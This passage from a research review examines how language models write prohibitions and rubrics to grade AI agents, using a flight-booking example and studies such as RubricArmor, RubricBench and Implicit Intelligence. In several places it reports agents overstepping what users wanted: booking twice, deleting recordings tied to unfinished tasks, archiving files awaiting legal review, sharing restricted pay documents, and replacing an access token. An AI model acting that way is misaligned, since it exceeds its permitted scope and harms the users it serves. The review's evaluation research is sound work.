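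Physical safety, which makes up 9.3% of the dataset, yields nothing useful here. The prompt should let the model answer "none", because otherwise the model will tend to invent an answer. Another 14.1% of the risks are miscellaneous, so it also makes sense to end the prompt with an open question.

### Looking for bad runs that pass

All of these methods depend on the model to think of what could go wrong. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also makes the model produce an example of it. Its system, RubricArmor, writes rubrics for text answers by repeatedly attacking and repairing a draft.

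The system first generates an ordinary rubric from the question. An attacker model then writes an answer that should satisfy every item but still fail the task, and explains what is wrong with it. A verifier confirms that the answer gets full marks. A quality judge, given the question, the answer and the alleged fault but not the rubric, decides whether the fault is real and serious. If it is, another model revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid items are intact. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision.

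In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The first rubric checks only the capital, so the answer gets full marks. The repaired rubric also catches the error about the continent.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers, one better than the other, and counted how often the better answer scored higher. Guessing would get about 50%. Across nine sets of questions on subjects including math, coding and safety, rubrics written directly from the question averaged 70.1%. RubricArmor averaged 77.1%, and the best competing method averaged 74.0%.

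The gain from attack and repair depends on which model writes the rubrics. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs, it raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score from 62.1% to 73.6%. GLM-5.1, which already wrote much better first drafts, improved only from 85.4% to 86.3%.

The rubrics also worked as rewards. Yang and colleagues trained three small models on 2,000 user queries, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. On one test of general instructions, the smallest model beat a reference model 24.3% of the time when trained with RubricArmor, compared with 18.2% when trained with directly written rubrics. For Qwen3-4B the difference was much smaller (42.4% against 41.7%).

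In one version, the attacker only described possible faults and didn't write a bad answer. Average accuracy was 71.7%, barely better than with direct rubrics, and on one set of chat questions it was 69.1%, compared with 74.7% for direct rubrics. Yang and colleagues suspect that rubric items based on unverified faults penalize good answers. Brainstorming constraints carries the same danger, because a model can name a risk without showing that it would matter.

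RubricArmor's rubrics also stayed short. On JudgeBench, they grew from an average of 4.4 items to 4.7. Most of the improvement came from better items rather than more items.

Every test of the method used text answers, so applying it to agents would be an extension. The attacker would have to write a run instead of an answer. It couldn't easily produce realistic screenshots, but it could describe the actions and the result: "The agent paid, but the page was slow, so it went back and paid again. The account now holds two tickets." That run satisfies a draft that asks for the right route and date, the lowest fare and an issued ticket. The quality judge would presumably confirm that the user would object, and the repair could be as small as changing "a ticket was issued" to "exactly one ticket was issued".

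But an imagined run might be impossible. Some sites reject duplicate bookings, so no run on them could break a prohibition against double booking, and that prohibition would add the same points to every score. The quality judge also checks whether a fault is serious, but not whether it is likely. An attacker could have the agent email the itinerary to the user's employer, which would be awful but probably very rare. Where developers control the software, it's safer to execute the bad run before changing the tests, as Abrich did by hand.

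### Making the items checkable

If the model returns "be careful with payment", one judge might pass the double-booking run because the agent checked the fare and the card number before it paid, while another might fail it because the agent paid twice. Both judgments are reasonable because the item doesn't define "careful".

With the constraint "Exactly one new booking exists", the judge can decide by counting the bookings made during the run. Two bookings are a failure, however careful the agent seemed. The word "new" is necessary because the user may already have other trips.

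In the prompt that writes RubricArmor's first draft, Yang and colleagues ask for items that have a clear pass boundary and check an outcome instead of prescribing a method. Each item should also contain the facts needed to judge it and not overlap with the others. The table applies these rules to some rough items for the flight task.

| Rough item | Problem | Checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful with payment. | It doesn't define a failure. | Exactly one new booking exists. |
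| Look for an existing booking before retrying. | It prescribes a method. | Exactly one new booking exists. |
| Protect personal data. | It doesn't name the data. | The agent left optional passport fields empty. |
| Do not change the account. | A new booking is itself a change. | The saved cards are the same as before the run. |

The first two rough items end up the same, so the clean-up step should merge them. "Do not book twice" and "do not pay twice" are harder to handle. A site could charge the card twice for one booking, so neither item covers the other. But a double booking usually breaks both, and the agent would lose points twice for one mistake. Combining them into a single item avoids the double penalty, though that item then checks two things.

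Rosset and colleagues had a similar problem with ordinary rubric items. If one item requires the correct neighborhood and the next requires a hotel search in that neighborhood, an agent that gets the neighborhood wrong loses points on both. In the flight rubric, an agent that never books a flight fails both "a ticket was issued" and "exactly one new booking exists". If the second item is changed to "no more than one new booking exists", the agent fails only the first.

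Automatic clean-up can also remove the exception from a prohibition. "Do not enter a passport number unless the booking requires it" has eleven words, one over Avenir-Web's limit. If the clean-up step drops the "unless" clause, a valid booking to London that requires a passport number will fail the item.

The Universal Verifier handles exceptions better because its rubric generator marks some items as conditional. In an example from Rosset and colleagues, the user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones. After the run, the judge determines which item's condition held and leaves the other item out of both the points earned and the points available. An item about the passport number could likewise count only when the site didn't require one.

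### Writing the list before seeing the run

An early version of the Universal Verifier wrote the rubric and scored the run in a single model call. Rosset and colleagues found that, with the run in its input, the model wrote lenient items that the agent could satisfy, or items that matched what the agent had done instead of what the task required. They report that they solved this problem by having the model write the rubric from the task alone and score the run in a separate stage. They also estimate that good rubric design produced about half of the improvement in agreement with human graders, but this estimate includes several other changes to the rubrics, and they call the evidence anecdotal.

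In the flight example, a model that has already seen the slow page and two confirmations might write "the agent recovered from a loading problem and obtained a ticket". The double-booking run would then earn full marks for the behavior that caused the duplicate.

A separate list also makes scores comparable. Yang and colleagues generated eight answers to each question during training and scored them with the same rubric. The training algorithm favors answers that score higher than the rest of their group. If every run had its own list, a run could score higher only because its list was easier.

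A developer could still collect side effects from earlier runs of a task, give them to the generator, and use the resulting list for every later run. Unexpected side effects in the run being graded are harder to handle, and the Universal Verifier's separate pass for side effects has to look at the finished run.

### A list for the flight task

The following illustrative list combines the methods above, but none of the systems in this section produced it. It assumes the user is logged in to an airline account with a saved card and has allowed the agent to pay.

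| | Prohibition | A method likely to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No more than one new booking exists, and the card was charged for no more than one. | Altering a permitted change |
| 2 | The saved cards and profile details are the same as before the run. | Fixed kinds of harm |
| 3 | The payment covers the fare, taxes and unavoidable fees, and nothing else. | Listing permitted changes |
| 4 | If the site did not require a passport number, the agent did not enter one. | Fixed kinds of harm |
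| 5 | The agent sent the itinerary to nobody but the user. | Fixed kinds of harm |
| 6 | Every reservation that the user already held is unchanged. | Altering a permitted change |
| 7 | The agent did not commit the user to any later charge. | Attacking the draft |

The last item covers a gap in the third. A free trial that starts charging next month adds nothing to today's receipt, so a run that accepts one would pass the first six items. An attacker could find this gap without knowing which airlines offer such trials.

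If the agent did not have permission to pay, the list would need an eighth item, "the agent asked before it paid", at least for developers who follow Awadallah and colleagues' policy. Items 2 and 6 are easy to write but may be hard to check, because a well-behaved agent has no reason to open the pages that show the user's cards and other trips.

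## How complete the generated lists are

The seven prohibitions in the flight list have at least one gap. An agent could pay for the ticket with airline miles that the user was saving for her honeymoon and still pass all seven items, because the account holds one new booking, the saved card is unchanged, and the payment covers only the fare and taxes. Most people would see the gap once somebody pointed it out, but a developer who generates lists for thousands of tasks can't read them all and needs some measure of how much a typical list leaves out.

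### Recall and precision

Let U be the set of unstated constraints that the user really has for a task, and L the generated list. Then

recall = |L ∩ U| / |U|

precision = |L ∩ U| / |L|

where L ∩ U contains the constraints that appear in both, and the bars mean "the number of". Recall is the share of the user's constraints that the model listed, and precision is the share of the model's items that are real constraints.

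For the flight, suppose the user has five unstated constraints: only one booking, no insurance, no change to the saved card, no change to her other trips, and no spending miles. The model lists the first three and adds "do not create an account", which she doesn't care about. Recall is 3/5, or 0.6, and precision is 3/4, or 0.75. Many papers combine the two into F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 0.67 here.

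Counting matches is harder when items differ in breadth. For example, the payment item in the flight list covers several extras that a user might list separately. Studies usually handle this by basing recall on the number of user constraints that match at least one generated item, and precision on the number of generated items that match at least one user constraint.

Recall also weights all constraints equally, but a constraint matters more for grading if agents break it often. Suppose agents on airline sites sometimes booked twice but almost never broke the user's other four constraints. A list containing only "no more than one booking" would have a recall of 0.2 but still catch most of the bad runs, while a list of the other four would have a recall of 0.8 and catch hardly any.

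### Three substitutes for the user's full list

Both formulas require U, but there is no agreed version of it. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, a study of requirements that developers leave out of their prompts, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out that no fixed set of requirements exists for a task, because developers and applications have different priorities. Users differ too. Annotators who judged possible writes in the office benchmark reached no clear majority on more than a quarter of them. Researchers therefore have to measure generated lists against something else.

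One substitute is a list that people write, but people forget to write down the obvious, probably for the same reasons that they leave it out of the instruction. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki et al., 2026) describes the criteria that experts apply when they review a text as often tacit, undocumented and hard to draw out by asking. If the human list is too short, a sensible generated item may match nothing on it and count as an invention, which makes measured precision too low. Measured recall is then probably too high, because the model probably also missed the constraints that no person thought of.

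Another substitute is agreement between lists that two models, or two people, write independently. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, by catching two samples of animals and counting how many are in both. If the lists have n₁ and n₂ items and share m of them, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m. Two flight lists of six prohibitions each, with four in common, give an estimate of nine. The lists contain eight different prohibitions between them, so the estimate implies that one is missing from both.

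The calculation assumes that finding a constraint on one list makes it no more likely to be on the other. That is false here, since almost any model will list insurance and few will list miles. The shared items are mostly the easy ones, so the estimate of the total is too low and the lists seem more complete than they are. Two models may also generate the same phantom criterion, because they learned from much the same text.

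A developer can also plant side effects in good runs, as Abrich did by hand, and calculate the share that break at least one item on the list. Nobody has to write a complete list for this test, and a broad item counts as a success if it covers the planted side effect. But somebody has to think of the side effects. If the same six kinds of harm guide both the planting and the list, the list will catch nearly every planted side effect, but both will omit other harms, such as spending the user's miles. Side effects from real runs make a better test. For example, agents on a business platform tried to replace an access token when the user had only asked to see it.

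### What people listed and models left out

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared generated lists with human ones item by item. The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers to users' instructions, each labeled with the answer people preferred. It tests judgments of written responses to chat, coding, science, instruction-following and safety prompts. It includes no web agents, and a list item can be any requirement, not just a prohibition.

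Annotators listed the requirements for each instruction without seeing the answers, just as a model would when writing prohibitions before a run. They also included requirements that an instruction only implies, such as rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for elderly people. Two annotators worked on each instruction separately, then a senior reviewer merged their lists, keeping only items that had consensus and removing any that were subjective or inessential. Most of the final lists have four to six items.

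The table shows how five published methods of generating lists compare with these human lists.

| Method | Items per list | Recall | Items that match nothing on the human list |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |

CheckEval did best, but it still missed nearly half of the human items, and about ten of its fifteen items matched no human item. Writing more items helped only a little. Auto-Rubric's lists are three times as long as RocketEval's, but their recall is only five points higher. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CheckEval did best because it starts from broad criteria that people wrote. Their explanation slightly supports giving a model fixed kinds of harm to work through.

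Zhang and colleagues call an unmatched item a hallucination, which seems too harsh. They describe their human lists as core requirements rather than exhaustive checklists, so a generated item can be reasonable and still have no match. They also had Claude 4.5 Haiku rate 732 model-written items and 574 human ones from 1 to 5 on how necessary each was to the user's intent. Haiku gave a 1, meaning irrelevant or invented, to 17.9% of the model-written items and 10.1% of the human ones.

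Models seem to write more unnecessary items than people do. But if Haiku's ratings are roughly right, most of the unmatched items concern something that could matter to the user. The ratings come from only one model, and it's odd that Haiku gave its lowest rating to a tenth of the items that survived expert review.

The quality of the list greatly affected the verdicts. Zhang and colleagues kept the judge and its instructions the same but replaced the judge's own list with the human one. Accuracy at choosing the preferred answer rose for all seven judge models, by between 22.1 percentage points (Gemini-3-Pro, from 60.4% to 82.5%) and 28.3 points (GPT-5.1, from 54.6% to 82.9%). Random guessing would get 50%.

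Human evaluators also did badly with generated lists. On 100 of the pairs, they chose the preferred answer 61% of the time with a list Gemini wrote, compared with 92% with a list a person wrote. So a better judge can't make up for a poor list, at least if the judge has to follow it. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary answers, because Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident.

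Much of what the models missed concerns when not to do what the user asks. In one example, the user writes "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The human list requires the answer to identify the missing rate and ask for it instead of guessing. The generated list checks the arithmetic, so it favors an answer that assumes 3% over one that asks for the rate. The office agents that forwarded one of two matching emails without asking made a similar mistake. If a model goes ahead with a request when it should not, the list it generates to grade its own answer can reward that mistake.

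The results on safety prompts are the most worrying for anyone who wants prohibitions. Accuracy on those pairs was between 25% and 39% with generated lists, well below the 50% expected from guessing. It was between 89% and 95% with human lists, which include when the assistant should refuse. There are only about 80 such pairs, and refusing a harmful request is not much like declining travel insurance, but this is the part of the benchmark where the human items most resemble prohibitions.

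### More thinking or more examples

Zhang and colleagues tried to fix incomplete lists by combining several generated lists and by asking the model to revise its first attempt, but neither method helped. When GPT-4o-mini used 32 sampled lists instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%. Gemini-3-Flash stayed at around 57% regardless of the number of lists. After two further rounds of revision, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy went from 46.7% to 45.7% and Gemini's from 58.0% to 58.2%.

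Human items helped much more than extra samples from a model. With two items taken at random from the human list, Gemini reached 75.4%, and with eight it reached 85.3%. The extra samples seem to repeat items the model already produces and add others that don't matter.

Later work closed most of the gap in accuracy without human lists. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) started from tens of thousands of pairs of answers in which people had preferred one to the other. They asked a model for an item that would distinguish the two answers in a pair, and collected these items in a shared bank. They trained a small selector to pick six items from the bank for a new instruction, without seeing any answers to it. The training concentrated on pairs that the bank still got wrong or only barely got right, and a model wrote plausible but worse answers to make the training harder.

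On RubricBench, the judge was 82.8% accurate with the selected items, compared with 83.1% with human lists and 59.0% with lists it wrote itself. The gap between the selected items and human lists was widest on safety, where accuracy was 83.8% and 92.5% respectively. Sun and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to rare, high-stakes distinctions, such as when to refuse, that human lists still capture better.

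High accuracy doesn't mean that the selected items would have high recall, since a list can identify the better answer even if it includes only a few of the items a person wrote. But the result suggests that the models lacked examples of what goes wrong more than they lacked time to think. RubricArmor's improvements also came from bad answers that the system had written out.

For an agent, the equivalent would be pairs of runs that both book the right flight, one of which also buys a second ticket as a side effect. Judging only whether the booking succeeded can't supply those pairs, because it doesn't distinguish the two runs, so someone would first have to notice the second ticket.

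### How strict a match has to be

RubricBench counts a generated item as a match only if it would accept and reject essentially the same answers as the human item. A language model applied this rule and agreed with human annotators on 79% of a sample of 200 items. Under a rule this strict, the broad payment item in the flight list might not match a user's "no travel insurance", even though it would fail any run that bought insurance. Measured recall would then be lower than the list's actual coverage.

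Looser matching rules can give almost any estimate of completeness. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) compared generated lists with physicians' lists for HealthBench, a set of health questions. They had Qwen3-14B write lists either directly from the question or after reading the physicians' lists for 20 similar questions. They then scored each physician's item from 0 to 1 for similarity to the closest generated item, and counted it as missed if the score was below a threshold.

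With Dhole and Agichtein's matching threshold set at 0.2, the model missed 56% of the physicians' items when it wrote directly and 41% when it had examples from similar tasks. The share of generated items that matched nothing also fell from 56% to 42%, although the lists written with examples were slightly more repetitive. At a threshold of 0.1, those lists missed only 2.4% of the physicians' items, so how complete they appear depends heavily on the threshold.

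*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with newer models. It compared lists from Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Opus-5 with physicians' lists for 105 HealthBench questions, using a language model to score similarity. F1 was around 0.5 with one definition of similarity and as low as 0.1 with another. A claim that a model finds half of the constraints therefore means little unless it states the matching rule. For prohibitions, a sensible rule would count a generated item as matching a user's constraint if breaking the constraint also breaks the item.

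HealthBench's lists include negative items, which take points away for things an answer should not do. One question comes from a woman in labor at a small rural health post without a surgery unit. The physicians penalize advice to boil eucalyptus or neem leaves for a fever, and advice to perform maneuvers that a person in labor can't do on herself. Qwen's direct list has general warnings, such as not playing down the urgency. The physicians' items are so specific that they seem to be reactions to particular bad answers, and it's hard to see how a model could predict the item about neem leaves from the question.

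Qwen's list also scores some items backwards, and a comparison of meaning would still count them as matches. One item reads "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care", and Qwen gave it −5 points. The judge adds an item's points when the answer satisfies it, so an answer that avoided the bad advice would lose five points. All five negative items on the list have this fault. It may partly explain why the physicians' own answers averaged −0.035 under the directly written lists and 0.366 under the physicians' lists. A developer who generates prohibitions should check that a run that obeys them gains points from each one.

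### Comparing scores instead of wording

Grading the same answers with a generated list and an expert list avoids having to decide which items match. If both lists rank the answers in the same order, their differences in wording may not matter. *GenRubric* (2026) ran this test on 700 questions in health, finance, law and research, with answers from eight models. It reports a rank correlation of only 0.29 between lists from Qwen3.5-397B and the expert lists, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

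Dhole and Agichtein got higher correlations on physicians' answers to different health questions, 0.43 for direct lists and 0.55 with the retrieved examples. Training the model on the physicians' lists made its wording more like theirs, but the correlation was 0.46, lower than with the retrieved examples, so lists worded like an expert's can still produce different grades.

This approach can detect a missing item only if some of the runs violate it. Suppose a developer grades eight flight-booking runs with two lists that are identical except that one includes "no more than one booking". If none of the eight agents booked twice, both lists rank the runs the same way and the missing item goes unnoticed. Side effects are uncommon, so this would happen often.

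Skalnes and colleagues get around this by spoiling answers on purpose, which makes their method the nearest thing to planted side effects in this literature. They took GPT-5.6-Terra's answers to the health questions and had it edit each one, changing as little as possible, until the answer failed every item on the physicians' list. Then they checked how many items on the generated list had noticed:

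transfer = (generated items passed before − generated items passed after) / generated items passed before

In the first test, an answer was edited to fail items on the physicians' list. Transfer is the resulting fractional drop in the number of generated items the answer passes. If it passed eight generated items before the edit and three afterwards, transfer is 5/8, or about 0.63. In the reverse test, the answer was edited to fail items on the generated list, and the effect was measured on the physicians' list. In a second pair of tests, answers were improved to pass one list and then checked for a higher score on the other.

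Answers spoiled using one list also scored substantially lower on the other, whichever list was used and for all three list-writing models. Improvements carried over very little. Editing answers to satisfy every item on Qwen's lists did not raise their scores on the physicians' lists, and doing the same with Opus-5's lists raised them by a small but statistically significant amount.

These results are fairly encouraging for prohibitions, which are meant to detect when something has gone wrong. But an answer that fails everything on a physician's list is bad in many ways, and even an incomplete list should detect some of them. It is harder to detect a single planted fault, as in the double-booking run, where everything else is right. These results provide little evidence of whether a generated list would do so.

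### Lists from different models

If two models list the same prohibitions, a developer might infer that little is missing. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) examines whether language models can design and apply their own criteria for evaluating text. It concludes that the models' judgments are "consistent within models but fragmented across them". Closed models such as GPT-4o agreed more and generalized better across models than open ones such as Llama.

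Asking the same model for a second list is a poor check of completeness because the model tends to repeat its ideas. A second model is more likely to add something. In the tweet-rewriting experiment by Wan and colleagues, for example, constraints from Llama reduced toxicity much more than constraints from Qwen. But if only one model lists a constraint, the other may have missed it or the first may have made it up, and only a user can say which.

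### Following a constraint without listing it

Models often do what users want without being told, but they may not be able to write those wants down as instructions. Most of the evidence that they meet unstated wants comes from *What Prompts Don't Say*. Yang and colleagues collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They took some from existing prompts and had GPT-4o generate the rest, both by considering what could go wrong and by reviewing smaller models' mistakes. They kept each requirement that at least one of three annotators considered important.

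They then wrote prompts that stated only 10 of a job's 20 requirements, ran them with GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3, and checked the outputs against all 20. They counted each requirement under each combination of model and prompt as one case. In 41.1% of the cases where the prompt left the requirement out, the model still met it more than 98% of the time.

Models met 70.7% of the unstated requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% of the conditional ones, such as warning about the weather when it matters for a trip. Yang and colleagues suspect that models learn universal habits in training, while conditional requirements cover corner cases that are hard to predict. Prohibitions for an agent are often conditional too, like the one about the passport number.

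The models are old, and o3-mini already did better than Llama, so newer models would probably meet more of the requirements, though they might not do so reliably. Yang and colleagues found that after a switch to a newer version of a model, large drops in accuracy were almost twice as common for requirements the prompt left out as for those it stated.

These results don't measure whether a model can list the requirements. An agent may decline insurance every time because it learned from demonstrations in which people declined it, and still omit it when asked to list prohibitions. Another agent may list "do not pay twice" and later pay twice when the page is slow. The 41.1% describes behavior, so treating it as recall could overstate or understate how many requirements a model can list.

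Yang and colleagues collected their requirements in a way that is closer to what a test of generated lists would need, because a model proposed items and people chose the important ones. But people who choose from a model's proposals can only remove bad items and can't add constraints the model omitted, so this kind of procedure can estimate precision but not recall.

In *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), restrictions that a model wrote from task descriptions alone prevented 74% of the unsafe outcomes that otherwise occurred. This figure measures harmful actions blocked rather than recall, the share of users' constraints that the model listed, and one broad restriction can block many actions. Zheng and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to harm that their software couldn't see or wasn't built to stop, rather than to missing restrictions.

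### An experiment on users' own constraints

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubric research, has a category for rubrics that capture what users expect but never state. However, none of the studies above scores prohibitions written for a web agent against the constraints of the people who would use it. RubricBench's 53.8% is the closest figure to a recall, but it was measured on written answers, using a strict matching rule and lists that experts had deliberately kept short.

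A direct test wouldn't be very hard to run. A researcher could take 100 short instructions for booking, shopping and email, and for each one recruit ten people who might plausibly give it. The tasks would run on replica sites to give the researcher a full record of what each run changed.

The participants would first write down everything the agent must not do. Then they would look at finished runs that all achieved the requested result, some with side effects and some without, and say what they objected to. This second step matters because people can often recognize a problem they couldn't have listed. Yoshida and colleagues similarly inferred reviewers' criteria from their comments on drafts. A model's predictions of new comments scored 4.93 out of 10 on average with the inferred criteria, compared with 2.90 without them.

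As many of the side effects as possible should come from real agents, with planted ones to fill the gaps. Each participant's constraints would be those she wrote down plus those she revealed by objecting to a run. The models would see only the instruction. For a list L and participants with constraint sets U₁ to Uₙ, average recall is

(|L ∩ U₁| / |U₁| + … + |L ∩ Uₙ| / |Uₙ|) / n

To decide whether the list L contains a constraint, the researcher would write a short description of a run that breaks only that constraint, then ask people whether the run fails any item on the list. Because people would be checking written descriptions, a judge's trouble reading screenshots couldn't affect the result. A broad item would count as covering the constraint if the run failed it.

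Measuring precision would take a separate step, in which other participants see generated and human-written constraints mixed together, without knowing which are which, and say whether they would mind if the agent broke each one. Their answers shouldn't be used to calculate recall, because that would add model-suggested constraints to the users' sets and make every model seem to find more of what users want.

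Recall could differ greatly between constraints that nearly everyone shares and one person's habits, and the average would not show it. It would make sense to report recall separately for constraints that, say, eight of the ten participants hold, because a list written from the instruction could only be expected to contain these. The researcher should also report how often real agents break the constraints that the lists miss, since overlooking a rare problem with loyalty miles matters much less than overlooking double payments.

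The comparison should also include a fixed list, such as the six kinds of prohibition from the flight example, reworded only enough to fit each task. If the fixed list did as well as the generated lists, a developer could write the prohibitions once instead of having a model generate new ones for every instruction.

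## Constraints that only the site or the account reveals

A list of constraints written from the instruction alone will miss those that depend on facts the instruction doesn't contain. Suppose the user who asks for the cheapest flight to Boston on June 3rd already has a ticket for that morning, which her husband bought through the same account last week. An agent that buys another leaves her with two tickets for one trip, but it still obeys all seven prohibitions in the flight list because it made only one new booking and left the old one unchanged.

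Or suppose she shares the saved card with her family, and this is a work trip. She would expect the agent to check before charging it. The list forbids changing the card but not paying with it.

The airline may also tick the insurance box in advance. The list covers this because it limits what the payment may include. "Do not add insurance" would work less well, since a lenient judge might pass an agent that left the box ticked because the agent hadn't added anything itself.

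The existing ticket is in the account before the run starts, the ticked box appears only at checkout, and the user may be the only one who knows that the family shares the card. A stronger model might list all three as possibilities, but it couldn't confirm any of them from the instruction.

### Testing whether agents look

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, February 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether agents discover such facts for themselves. It grades what agents do and doesn't ask them to write down constraints, so its scores don't measure recall.

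Each of the 205 scenarios is a small simulated iPhone described in a text file. The file contains the user's request, the setting, and three to five apps or system features, each with its current state and a few available actions. It also contains hidden rules about what the actions do, and a rubric. Claude Opus 4.5 simulates the phone by reading the file and returning the result of each action. The agent sees the request and the available actions, but it has to query the apps to learn their state. It never sees the hidden rules or the rubric.

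| Category | Scenarios | Example request | What the user leaves unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reasoning | 70 | Turn on Do Not Disturb (during a medical appointment) | Emergency contacts may still need to get through |
| Catastrophic risk | 56 | Delete old documents to free up space | Keep active projects and files without a backup |
| Privacy and security | 46 | Forward the project email thread to the new vendor | Remove internal comments about pricing |
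| Accessibility | 33 | Set up video calling with my grandmother | The user has impaired vision and needs larger fonts |

The agent can take up to 50 steps. GPT-5.2 then checks its actions and the phone's final state against each rubric item. A run passes only if it satisfies every item.

GPT-5.2-pro did best of the 16 models in the paper, passing 48.3% of the scenarios and satisfying 72.7% of the items in an average scenario. The weakest model, Gemma 3n E4B, passed 4.9% of the scenarios.

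Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's company, Labelbox, lists 30 models and settings on the benchmark's latest leaderboard, dated March 10, 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 is first at 53.2%, while the newer Claude Opus 4.7 scored 45.9% and GPT-5.4 Pro 43.9%. The margins of error are between six and seven points, so it's unclear whether the newer models are worse, but they are not obviously better. The leaderboard doesn't include later models.

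One scenario on the leaderboard page resembles the flight example. A user asks the agent to delete old interview recordings to free up storage. Four of the six recordings are past the 90-day retention limit, but two of those four belong to unfinished tasks in the Reminders app. GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the two strongest models overall, deleted all four. Gemini 3 Flash, which passed only 30.2% of the scenarios, checked Reminders and deleted only the two that weren't tied to unfinished tasks.

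Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 runs that satisfied some items but not others, and found that agents often acted without checking their surroundings. In a task to archive old documents, 68% of the agents didn't check the review status and archived files that were waiting for legal review. Letting models think for longer changed pass rates by only −3.4 to +1.5 percentage points, which makes sense because an agent has to open an app to find out what is in it.

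*BlindToChange* (2026) notes that agents in two other benchmarks, one on travel and shopping plans and one on map searches, also rarely looked for missing information, even when a single tool call would have revealed it. Training may be partly responsible. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) points out that developers typically optimize agents to finish in as few steps as possible, which discourages exploring.

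The missing facts affect the judge as well as the generator. A model given the request to delete old recordings could easily write "do not delete recordings the user still needs". That is a good item, but a judge that doesn't know about the unfinished tasks would still pass a run that deleted all four recordings.

### Limits of a simulated phone

A simulation lets agents delete files without harming anyone, and it lets the grader inspect the phone's complete final state, which a judge on a live airline site can't do. It is also fairly repeatable. When Sirdeshmukh and Wetter repeated the same actions, Claude Opus 4.5 returned exactly the same result 93.3% of the time, compared with about 84% for GPT-5 and 85% for Gemini 3 Pro. They call the simulation deterministic, which slightly overstates these results.

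The pass rates don't measure how often agents go wrong on ordinary requests, because the scenarios are deliberately hard. A language model drafted each scenario and revised it when an agent passed. People then refined the drafts and kept only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. The drafting instructions also require a world in which the wrong action succeeds without warning. A real airline site might warn a customer who already has a ticket for that day.

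The phone is easier than a website in another way. It has at most five apps or features, with about four actions in each, so an agent could check nearly everything in a few steps. An airline account has many more pages, most of them irrelevant to the task.

It is also uncertain whether real users share the expectations in the rubrics. Two experts had to agree with each scenario's writer that the expectation was reasonable, but Sirdeshmukh and Wetter acknowledge that the scenarios reflect their own perspectives. Some scenarios also test specialist knowledge. In one, the phone can't caption speech in Swahili, and the agent is supposed to choose British English because the user is in Kenya.

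A model drafted these rubrics, but it invented each trap together with the rubric item that catches it. The rubrics therefore don't show that a model can list the traps in an account that somebody else set up.

### Giving the generator the starting state

The most direct remedy is to give the generator the account's contents before the run starts. If it can read the list of upcoming trips, it can write "do not buy another ticket to Boston for June 3rd without asking".

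In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) tested five models as workplace agents on requests that look harmless but break company policy. In one, a user asks the agent to share everything in the onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the folder's three files is a staffing document with pay guidance that only HR and managers may see, but nothing the agent can read reveals this restriction. Each model broke the policy in between 54 and 59 of 60 such cases.

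Wu and Gong also built a checker, Sentinel, that has the missing facts. It keeps a map of the company's people and documents, including who may see what. When the agent proposes an action, Sentinel applies it to a copy of the map and tests the result against seven rules. Its decisions were 93.0% accurate, compared with 68.8% for a filter that looked only at the content of each action. The facts helped, but Wu and Gong designed the seven rules to cover the benchmark's eight kinds of violation, so the result provides little evidence about whether a model could write suitable rules from the same facts.

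An account's history can also reveal personal preferences. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, agents' accuracy fell by over a third when they had no demonstrations of the person's earlier choices. *MapSatisfyBench* (2026) uses people's behavior after a map search to work out which unstated needs affected their decision. It then discards any need that had no supporting evidence before the agent had to respond. The same rule would be fair for a flight rubric. If nothing in the account suggests that the user dislikes early departures, the agent shouldn't lose points for booking one.

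Finding constraints in a real user's account means giving another model the user's trips, cards and contacts. On a replica site the developer invented the accounts, so privacy isn't a problem, but each starting state needs its own list of constraints. A model that reads a long account history may also turn irrelevant details into prohibitions.

The starting state doesn't show how the system will react to an agent's actions. *World of Workflows* (2026) tests agents on business software in which background processes respond to what the agents do. For example, assigning a piece of equipment to an employee can cause the system to remove that employee's security clearance. Similarly, the user's account may not show that an airline's checkout page ticks the insurance box.

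### Items that count only when a condition holds

The generator can write a conditional criterion without knowing whether the user has another ticket, such as "if the user already had a ticket to Boston for June 3rd, the agent asked before buying another". The judge then finds out whether the condition held.

Rosset and colleagues give an example of how such an item affects the Universal Verifier's score. The user wants the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi, leaving on November 24 and returning on November 27. If there are no flights, the agent should report that instead. The rubric has three items, and the last one counts only if direct flights exist.

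In the run they graded, the flights existed. The right-hand column below shows what the same work would have earned if they hadn't.

| Item | Direct flights exist | No direct flights |
|---|---|---|
| Run the flight search | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| Find out whether there are direct flights | 7/7 | 7/7 |
| Report the window-seat price | 1/4 | Left out |
| Score | 10/13 (0.77) | 9/9 (1.00) |

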